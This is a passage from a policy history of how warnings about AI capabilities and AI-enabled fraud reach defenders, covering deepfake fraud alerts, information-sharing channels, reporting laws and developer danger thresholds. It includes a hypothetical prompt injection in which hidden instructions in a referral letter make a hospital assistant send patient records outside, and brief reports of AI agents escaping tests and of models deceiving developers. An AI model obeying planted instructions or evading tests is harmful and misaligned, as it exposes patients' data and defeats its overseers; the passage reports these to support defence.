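The coordinator would be cheap compared with the preparations defenders would have to make. The June 2024 proposal budgeted about $8 million a year for it, three-quarters of that for 15 staff, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The zoning taxonomy included no budget, though the institutes would need secure computers and staff with clearances. If a thousand hospitals each spent £300,000 on preparing, as the hypothetical one would, the total would be £300 million. Neither design specifies who should pay for this, and a hospital that couldn't afford to prepare would be no safer for having received the warning.

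Both designs try to protect developers from being punished for what they report. Coordinated disclosure would exempt trade secrets in reports from freedom of information requests and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Pistillo and Stix chose safety institutes as recipients partly because most of them are not regulators. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so they suggested a firewall between the staff who receive reports and the staff who enforce the rules, or a guarantee that a company will not suffer for reporting in good faith. Neither design addresses defenders' liability. A hospital that received a warning, could not afford to act on it and then suffered an attack might be in a worse position in court than one that had received no warning.

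Secrecy is a more serious problem for the zoning taxonomy. It is justified, since a leak could help attackers or push rival developers to hurry. But under this scheme, the closer a capability comes to the red line, the fewer people may know about it. The hospital's technicians have no clearance, so they would be shut out when they most need to act. A practice from intelligence agencies could help. They write some reports with a "tearline", below which is a version for recipients without access to the full report. Pistillo and Stix mention tearlines for exchanges between institutes in different countries, but a tearline version for hospitals could leave out the model's name and the test results and list only which systems to isolate first.

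Coordinated disclosure guards against false alarms by having a government laboratory repeat the test before the warning spreads. In the imagined case this took two weeks, which is acceptable when the margin is 30 days or more. The zoning taxonomy would produce many more warnings that lead to nothing, because most of them would concern early skills. These warnings can still be useful if the response is proportionate. Suppose a precursor implies a 2% chance of an attack that would cost the hospital £6 million. The expected loss is £120,000, so full preparation at £300,000 is not worthwhile, but a measure that prevents the loss for less than £120,000 is. The hospital might test its backups now and put off replacing its archive until the model reaches a later zone.

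Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 worried that if defenders respond only to sudden jumps, many small improvements can add up to a serious danger without setting off an alarm. The zones are better at catching gradual progress, and a coordinator is better at getting a confirmed finding to the people who can use it, so a working system would probably need both.

### Which parts governments built

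Testing before release continued in the United States after the change of government, but the federal duty to report ended. By 2026 the institutes' findings were reaching cyber agencies, as they did after the Zero Energy test. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the government's approach as largely voluntary and listed mandatory testing as an option Congress might consider.

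President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two years after the proposal. It ordered a coordinator of sorts, a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, and asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order mainly covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure and created no equivalent of the working group on biological weapons, so it helped DNA synthesis companies much less than it helped banks.

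Nobody built the common scale of zones, and developers kept declaring danger levels under their own frameworks. A hospital that hears of a "high" risk from one company and a "critical" risk from another therefore has to work out how the two compare.

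## 2023 to 2026: financial regulators warn about deepfakes and AI fraud

Most official warnings about AI fraud reached banks and their customers after criminals had started committing it. The frauds use deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, videos, recordings or documents made or altered with AI. A criminal can use a cloned voice to pose as a grandson in trouble, or a generated driving licence to open a bank account under a false name. The tools were publicly available and some were open-source, so no developer could hold the capability back while banks prepared.

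On 20 March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned that a scammer could clone a relative's voice from a short audio clip, perhaps one posted online. The FTC advised people to call the relative on a number they knew, and to suspect anyone who asked for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift cards. That week, MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative* (2023) described voice clones as one of the latest techniques criminals were using.

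Readers who commented under the alert that day had already received such calls. One had received two, and wrote that the caller "sounded just like my grandson". This is weak evidence of AI. The scam is older than the technology (one reader's in-laws had a similar call about five years earlier), and a frightened grandparent can mistake a stranger's voice for a familiar one. A comment posted four days later is more convincing. It describes a voicemail in which a friend had supposedly been jailed in Mexico. The voice sounded authentic, but it had a metallic echo, and the speech was slightly too slow and included phrases the friend never used.

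### How late were the warnings?

Nobody knows exactly when criminals first had voice cloning, but they evidently had it by the time of the FTC's alert. Each later notice therefore lagged behind criminals' access to the technology by at least the time since that alert.

| Notice | Date | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|
| FTC alert on cloned voices | 20 March 2023 | 0 |
| Guidance on deepfakes for organisations, from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA | September 2023 | 6 months |
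| Securities and Exchange Commission alert on AI and investment fraud | 25 January 2024 | 10 months |
| Letter to firms from New York's financial regulator | 16 October 2024 | 19 months |
| US Treasury alert to banks on deepfakes | 13 November 2024 | 20 months |
| Speech to bankers by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | 22 July 2025 | 28 months |

A lag is a negative lead time, so any defender who needed time to prepare had a negative margin. In its letter, New York's Department of Financial Services advised firms to avoid verifying people by text message, voice or video. According to Orrick (2024), it also advised them to assess their risks, control access to their systems and manage their data well by 1 November 2025. For a firm that took until then, subtracting a preparation time of about 12 months from a lead time of −19 months gives a margin of roughly −31 months.

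The letter also had limited force. It applied only to firms the department regulates, as Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, and it added no requirements to the state's existing cybersecurity regulation.

Meanwhile, criminals were moving from fake voices to fake video. In February 2024, eight months before the New York letter, CNN reported that a finance worker in Hong Kong had paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

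### What the Treasury knew, and how

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury to which banks report suspicious activity, issued the November 2024 alert. FinCEN (2024) based it on those reports, public sources, and information from law enforcement and other agencies. It did not list AI developers among its sources, but it mentioned their promises to prevent misuse and cautioned that criminals might find ways around the safeguards.

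FinCEN's warnings are late partly by design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) explains that a 2020 law requires FinCEN to publish threat patterns that it finds in banks' filings. A pattern can appear there only after criminals have tried something, banks have noticed, and enough of them have reported it. FinCEN saw reports of suspected deepfakes increase from 2023, so its alert came between 10 and 22 months after the increase began. But its evidence came from attacks on real banks, whereas the result from AISI's simulated network might not hold outside a test.

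The reports described criminals who altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passport cards. Some combined these with stolen personal details to create fictitious identities. The criminals then opened accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque, credit card and unemployment fraud. Banks often caught the fakes only when they re-examined the documents used to open the account.

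FinCEN gave banks nine red flags. Five concern the fake itself:

- a photo that looks altered, or does not fit the customer's stated age
- identity documents that contradict each other
- an identity photo that matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces
- a photo or video that deepfake detection software flags
- text in the customer's profile or answers that software flags as AI-generated

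The other four concern the customer's behaviour or circumstances:

- using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, or asking to switch to another means of communication after suspicious technical glitches
- refusing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- a location or device that does not fit the identity documents
- a new or little-used account with rapid transactions, large payments to risky recipients such as gambling sites, or many rejected payments

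FinCEN cautioned that no single red flag proves fraud. Better image generators will make altered photos harder to spot, but red flags based on money transfers will stay useful longer, because a thief with a perfect fake still has to move the money out of the account.

### Turning a warning into data

FinCEN also asked banks to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a particular field of any related suspicious activity report and again in the report's written account. Banks and similar institutions filed 1.5 million fraud-related reports in 2024, according to American Banker's *Fraud and scams plateaued but got more expensive in 2024*. The shared term lets an analyst find related reports with one search, even if one bank writes "AI-generated licence" and another writes "altered photo".

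Two alerts from 2023 show what FinCEN can learn this way. One concerned "pig butchering", in which scammers win a victim's trust online and then persuade them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) describes the resulting study of more than 33,000 reports, which about 1,300 institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025. The reports involved about $12.7 billion, and their number grew by nearly 11% a month. Each institution typically saw only one phase of a scam, but FinCEN could piece together the sequence from their combined reports. Banks that saw different phases of the same scam may have reported the same money, so the total is better read as suspected activity than as a measured loss.

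The other alert concerned human smuggling, not AI, but the study based on it shows more of what regulators can learn when filers use a shared term. Mondaq's *Following The Money* reports that FinCEN found 67,540 filings with the alert's code. Money services businesses filed about 97% of them, but the 3% from banks and similar institutions accounted for 61% of the money. FinCEN also counted how often the money services businesses noted each warning sign. They could find no family connection between sender and recipient in 57% of cases, and 13% involved money sent along known migration routes. Banks could use a similar count for deepfakes to learn which of the nine red flags appear most often, and whether any have stopped appearing as the fakes improve.

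FinCEN does not seem to have published a count of deepfake reports yet. The pig-butchering study came three years after its alert, and the smuggling study 43 months after. At that pace, a deepfake study would appear between November 2027 and June 2028. It would include only the fakes that banks noticed. If reports fell, fraud might have declined, or the fakes might have become good enough to escape notice.

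Collecting such reports in one place is itself risky. In late 2026, FinCEN took some of its systems offline after an intruder gained access to part of them, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

### Altman at the Federal Reserve

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned banks directly at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025. He said he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, letting customers get into an account by saying a phrase over the telephone. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025).

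Banks had heard similar warnings before Altman's speech. New York's regulator had advised against voice authentication nine months earlier. American Banker's *Open AI CEO Altman warns of 'impending fraud crisis'* notes that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had also warned at another conference that deepfakes could defeat banks' voice checks. In May 2023, 26 months before the speech, a reader of the FTC's alert had asked about voice verification on financial accounts.

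Altman did add something regulators could not have learned from bank filings. He said that the technology developers were holding back still existed, and that "some bad actor is going to release it" very soon. This was advance notice from someone in a position to know, but it gave banks no date to plan around. Altman also expected video clones to become convincing, but the Hong Kong company had lost its $25 million to one at least 17 months earlier.

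Altman's warning reached a regulator without passing through a relay body. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, was on stage with him and replied that new ways to verify people "might be something we can think about partnering on", which did not commit the Federal Reserve to anything. Five weeks earlier, federal bank regulators had asked the public for ideas on reducing payments fraud, particularly cheque fraud, according to Mondo Visione's *Office Of The Comptroller Of The US Currency Advances Key Priorities*. They were following the evidence they had, since just over a third of banks' fraud-related reports in 2024 concerned cheques. But bank filings are poor evidence of a type of fraud that is not yet common.

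### What a late advisory can still do

An advisory that comes too late for the first victims can still protect later ones, and losses remain large. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*. Reported losses to digital asset investment scams, which include pig butchering, rose from $907 million in 2021 to $7.2 billion in 2025, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Sounds The Alarm On Digital Asset Investment Scam Centers*. Both totals include fraud committed without AI, so they do not show how much deepfakes cost victims or whether the advisories saved anyone money.

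How much a late advisory helps depends mainly on how quickly people can follow it. A grandmother who reads the FTC's alert can protect herself the same day, because phoning her grandson to check takes a minute. A bank that relies on voiceprints remains exposed until it has chosen a replacement, installed it and moved its customers over, so each month the warning is delayed probably adds a month of exposure.

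A late advisory can also help a bank find fraud it has missed. After reading FinCEN's alert, a bank could recheck the documents used to open its newer accounts and close any that criminals had opened, perhaps before they laundered much money through them. An early warning could not have described the forged documents or payment patterns in such detail, because few banks had seen them.

As deepfakes improve, the most durable advice may be to watch how victims raise money, because a bank can do this without deciding whether the face or voice that deceived its customer was real. According to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them*, FinCEN found that victims often emptied their bank accounts first, then sold investments and drew on retirement savings, and finally borrowed against their homes or on credit cards. Banks often discovered the scam only after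 major losses, but some persuaded the customer not to pay or recalled the money in time.

### The advisories of 2026

In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that AI could facilitate fraud and make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The OCC also pointed to AI tools that banks could use to defend themselves, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). On fraud, the warning added little to the more detailed one that FinCEN had given banks 18 months earlier.

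On 3 September 2026, FinCEN issued a more specific alert about the overseas scam centres behind much of the pig butchering. The centres' operators had adopted AI tools to expand and refine their schemes. The alert gave banks 16 red flags and another search term, "FIN-2026-SCAMCENTERS". FinCEN had asked banks in 2024 to include every term that applies, so a report on a scam centre that used a deepfake should carry both this term and the deepfake one. If banks do this consistently, FinCEN could count the reports that carry both and estimate how often the centres' detected scams involve deepfakes.

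The OCC addressed AI again on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC, citing a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies usually called AI. The framework covers banks' own use of these systems and creates no new requirements.

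The OCC's guidance bears on fraud mainly where AI releases fraud holds, the blocks that banks place on suspicious payments. Examiners may look closely at this use. If an AI system can lift a hold by itself, a criminal who deceives the system gets the money without deceiving an employee. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC judges such systems more by what could go wrong than by how advanced they are. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. For riskier uses, examiners may expect tighter limits on what the system can do alone, tests that simulate attacks, and human reviewers with the time and authority to stop a payment. The guidance came early enough for banks that have not yet let AI release fraud holds, because they can put these protections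 in place first.

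## 2025: voluntary channels on paper and the first duties to report

In 2025 the US government and the AI industry each set up a voluntary channel for security information about AI, and California and the European Union began requiring some reports. FinCEN had to wait for banks to report fraud, but a developer using one of these channels could in principle warn defenders before anyone committed a crime. In practice that depends on what information each channel covers and who may receive it.

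### The CISA playbook

CISA, the US cyber agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on 14 January 2025. It explains how organisations can share AI security information with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's programme for working with companies and other governments. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and partner countries helped shape the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI hosted the exercises.

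Organisations that develop, supply or use AI can all submit information, and nobody has to. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) asks JCDC's partners to pass on malicious activity, trends, assessments and forthcoming publications as a matter of routine. For a particular incident or vulnerability it provides a checklist. Organisations outside JCDC can write to the same email address, and CISA accepts reports that leave parts of the checklist blank. The checklist covers:

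- what happened, and how confident the sender is
- how the sender detected it
- weaknesses in the systems and networks involved
- the AI model and software affected
- the users or victims
- wider effects, such as whether the attacker moved on to other systems
- what the sender has done to limit the damage
- the attacker's identity and methods, if known
- technical data, including the text the attacker gave the model and the model's response

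Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise referral letters. Someone hides instructions in a letter, and the assistant follows them, sending patient records to an outside address. The hospital's head of security emails JCDC the name and version of the model, the letter, the assistant's output, the outside address and the time of the attack. She adds that she has switched the assistant off. She marks the message TLP:GREEN, so CISA may share it with other security teams but not with the public.

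CISA first sorts the report by urgency. Its analysts then check it, remove the hospital's name and add anything they know from other sources, such as who else has seen the outside address. They can notify other victims, send hospitals a way to detect similar letters, and work with partners against the attacker's infrastructure. If the head of security had instead built a working demonstration of the attack that nobody else knew about, CISA would want her to send it through its web page for reporting vulnerabilities, because it is too sensitive for email.

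The checklist suits this hospital, but it would not suit a developer that discovers its unreleased model can break into the archives where hospitals keep scans. The developer could name the model, but it would have no attacker, victim or incident to describe. It could report any flaws the model had found in specific archive programs, and it could send the general finding as a routine "assessment", for which the checklist has no heading. The fact sheet also places AI safety topics, including "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", outside the playbook's scope, and leaves organisations to handle them under their own procedures. The playbook is therefore mainly for attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) likewise described it as a plan for sharing details of threats to AI models.

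CISA has also had less capacity to pass on what it receives. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and blamed cuts in federal cybersecurity funding and staff. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, CISA had no visible role in the White House's latest AI security project.

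### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The developers' own agreement does cover capabilities. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
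- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models are among those most likely to bring a new capability to ordinary criminals. If Zhipu AI learned that its next model could break into hospital networks, the agreement would give it neither a way nor a reason to tell the American developers.

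If a member makes this discovery instead, it can tell the other members through the Forum's confidential channel, and they may use the information only for purposes that make advanced AI safer. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes. A member may test its own models for the same ability, strengthen its safeguards and monitoring, or repair weaknesses in its own systems. The list does not include warning a hospital or a software maintainer. Some hospitals could still benefit without knowing it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud computers for many organisations and could repair weaknesses in those computers.

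The Forum has published little about how members have used the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use prompts", requests to a model that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update says that members shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, but it gives no example of a capability of concern. It also does not say how many reports members sent or how soon after a discovery. In May the Forum said that the sharing had led to concrete security improvements at member firms, again without an example. Some secrecy is reasonable, but without dates outsiders cannot tell whether a warning arrived early enough to be useful.

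The Forum's director gave a House subcommittee some indirect evidence on 4 June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argued that the cyber skills of the latest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, continued a long trend and "should not have come as a surprise". Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within about a year. The best models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. There were also more direct signs in 2025. That spring, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI models to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that summer Google reported that its AI agent had found about 20 more.

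The software engineering scores are weak evidence, because a model can be good at fixing programs and still be bad at breaking into networks. The vulnerability findings are stronger evidence and were public at the time. But if the trend was as clear as Meserole said, the channels communicated it poorly. He acknowledged that policymakers had been relatively unaware of it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Forum's members had already had an agreement covering such capabilities for a year.

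Defenders that are not AI companies get little directly from the agreement. They can read what the Forum publishes on its website, and they are safer when its members fix a shared jailbreak. The Forum planned to widen the channel in 2026, starting with other developers of advanced AI. In May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. According to Meserole, many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI. He said all these channels complement the work of the sector centres.

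### Sector centres and the proposed AI centre

A hospital is most likely to hear a warning through its sector centre. Banks have had one, FS-ISAC, since 1999, and hospitals, insurers and drug makers have had Health-ISAC since 2010. Both are non-profits and depend mainly on their members for money and information. A bank that discovers an attack sends its centre a report, anonymously if it prefers. The centre's analysts check the report, give it a TLP label and pass it to other members. Large banks can feed a list of hostile internet addresses straight into their security software, so the report may protect them within minutes.

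A capability warning takes a centre longer to handle because its analysts must first work out what the finding means for their members. They might advise banks to update software faster and monitor payment systems more closely. With hospitals, they might start with old scanners that can't be updated, and tell staff how to keep treating patients if the network fails. A small hospital might not be able to do this work.

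Companies can set up a new centre when they think the existing ones leave a gap. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) describes how eight US communications companies did so to improve threat detection across their networks, partly because AI was making attacks more sophisticated. Their heads of security formed its first board, and a former CISA and FBI official runs it. State and local governments also have a centre, which the Department of Homeland Security designated in 2010 as their main source of round-the-clock monitoring and threat intelligence. Senate Democrats wrote to the department to ask how it would help these governments get vulnerable systems patched before hackers using AI could exploit them. Many small organisations do not belong to a centre, and centres can help only the organisations they reach.

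In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended a centre for AI. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director would set up this AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre not tied to a particular sector. The recommendation appeared in a part of the plan about protecting infrastructure operators' AI systems from hackers, so the centre might have had the same gap as the CISA playbook.

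IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, welcomed the attention to threat sharing but argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole similarly testified that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. A hospital's technicians already read messages from Health-ISAC, and a second source would give them more to check. But a developer with an urgent finding would have to contact a dozen or more centres, few of which are likely to employ anyone who can judge a test of an AI model. An office like the coordinator proposed in 2024 could solve both problems if it passed findings on only through the existing centres.

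The AI-ISAC made slow progress. By February 2026, more than six months had passed since the plan, longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. That month Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the center the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he said at the same event that the administration wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that came out of the 2026 executive order, meets a narrower need because it deals with software vulnerabilities that AI has found.

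### The law that protects sharing

Lawyers often advise a company against telling its competitors or the government about an attack. The companies might appear to be colluding, a customer might sue, a regulator might use the information to punish the company, or a journalist might obtain it through a freedom of information request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk for American companies that follow its rules when they share. It limits their liability, including under antitrust law, exempts what they share from freedom of information requests, and stops regulators from using it in enforcement. It also protects companies that monitor their own networks for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping laws, according to CNA.

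The protection covers only two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator might be a hostile internet address, a flaw in a program or a method of exploiting it. According to CISA's fact sheet, information about AI is protected only if it fits one of these definitions. The outside address in the hospital's report fits easily. A developer's finding that its model can take over a company network in 15 hours is harder to fit, because it describes no particular attack or flaw. Attaching the methods the model used would strengthen the developer's case, but those details would also help attackers most if they leaked.

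Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument for applying the existing definitions to much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to update them to cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what developers may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that developers voluntarily give the government. His request suggests that the Forum's members still had legal doubts more than a year after signing their agreement.

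The Act has also become unreliable. Congress passed it in 2015 with a ten-year term, and since that term ended has renewed it only for months at a time.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| Several days after 30 January | Lapsed again |
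| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a second renewal |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a third renewal |

*Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the dates of the two lapses, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the December date.

The lapses did not stop companies from sharing. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued during the first lapse, although companies had to reconsider the legal risk. Daniel had not seen "too much change" by October 2026, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That would matter a great deal for capability warnings, because many of the AI developers and small defenders that would need to exchange them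 are new to this kind of sharing.

A long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, a subject the 2015 Act does not cover. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the Act with CISA, an agency with the same initials that Paul has criticised for trying to influence online content.

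The House found another route in its annual defence bill, which would extend the Act until 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations, including groups from banking, healthcare and water, urged Congress in November to keep this provision. The Senate had not yet begun to debate its own version of the bill. On 1 December, when AISI announced the Zero Energy result, the Act had ten days left. Another short-term funding law appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The previous one had extended the Act, so a further renewal of a few months was a reasonable guess. That would be too short for a hospital group that wants to sign a three-year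 agreement to exchange warnings with its suppliers.

### Compulsory reports in California and Europe

Some companies have been slow to disclose bad news voluntarily. According to CNA, developers often took weeks or months to reveal that their AI agents had escaped from tests, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise while the government was trying to catch up.

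By the end of 2025, California and the European Union had passed laws that require reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the AI Act duties it covers, and signing is the simplest way to show that they do.

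| | SB 53 (as enacted) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports without an incident | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | A report on each model's serious risks, by the time of its release |

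A finding that a model can break into hospital computer systems would not by itself be an incident under either scheme. SB 53 defines incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and other catastrophic harm, though it also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The reports that developers must file without an incident are closer to capability warnings. California's summaries may cover unreleased models, which neither system cards nor the 2023 White House commitments guaranteed. However, they cover only the risks of the developer's own use of a model, so they could leave out the harm a criminal could do with it.

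California also restricts these internal-use summaries more tightly than its incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised information about them each year. It must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. As in the zoning taxonomy, the fewest people can read the reports that would be most useful to a hospital. The same office houses the state's cybersecurity centre, which already sends alerts to local defenders. Its staff could write tearline versions of the summaries for hospitals, but SB 53 does not require them to.

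In Europe, the AI Act requires officials to keep developers' information confidential, but officials may still exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell national cyber agencies that a new model puts hospitals at risk. It has no specific duty to do so, and it may not have much time. The code lets a developer that has acted in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version on time.

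Suppose a developer releases such a model on day 30 and uses the whole extension, so the full report arrives on day 51. If the AI Office waits for that report and warns hospitals the same day, the hypothetical hospital that needs 90 days to prepare is ready on day 141, nine days before the attackers. If the AI Office acts on the interim report instead, the hospital is ready 30 days before the attackers.

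Several of the Forum's objections to compulsory reporting apply to both laws. It warns that a loose definition could bury serious reports among trivial ones, that companies will share less voluntarily if doing so could trigger a legal duty, and that companies with too short a deadline will report before they understand what happened. The concern about deadlines is reasonable for incidents, which companies must investigate from scratch. It is weaker for capabilities, because developers discover most of these in planned tests and already write up many of the results for their system cards. A law could ask for a one-page summary within a few days of a serious finding and the full analysis later.

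The US government was also considering national rules by late 2026. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA. It also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Such reports would help a hospital learn from attacks on others, but the standards would also have to cover what developers find in their own tests to warn the hospital before the first attack.

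## 2025 to 2026: developers declare biological and cyber thresholds

In May 2025 AI developers began making threshold designations, which are announcements that a model has reached, or might have reached, a danger level in the developer's own safety framework. Most early designations were precautionary, meaning that the developer switched on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that its model had reached the level.

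Developers have a good reason to treat a model as dangerous when they are unsure, because refusing some biologists' reasonable questions is less harmful than risking that somebody uses the model to make a weapon. But a precautionary designation is hard for a defender to interpret, because the announcement reads the same whether the developer thinks the model is 10% or 90% likely to be dangerous.

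### What the levels mean

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections. In 2025, the danger level that triggered it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was called CBRN-3. Anthropic later replaced CBRN-3 with two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons.

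| Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful assistance" to beginners who have some basic training, so that they can make a biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
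| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
| Anthropic CBRN-3 (triggers ASL-3) | "Significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons |
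| Anthropic CB-2 | Give capable groups significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage |

For biology, OpenAI's High, CBRN-3 and CB-1 describe nearly the same danger, so a public health laboratory can treat them as roughly equivalent.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that the model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and reserved the right to remove them.

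Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company acknowledged that models in the near future might need ASL-3 when it launched Sonnet 3.7, three months before the decision. Its policy also required the stronger protections for a model unless Anthropic had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the danger level.

The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because a model's parameters fill a very large file, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft. A theft would also affect defenders outside the company, because a stolen model has no safeguards and would end their lead time immediately.

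Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and had met a wider group of experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum. But its public report left out the details of the attacks that worried it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, so a public health laboratory could not have learned from the report which diseases to prepare for. The announcement gave no advice to such laboratories or to DNA synthesis companies. Anthropic mainly hoped that its report would help other AI companies build similar protections.

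### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

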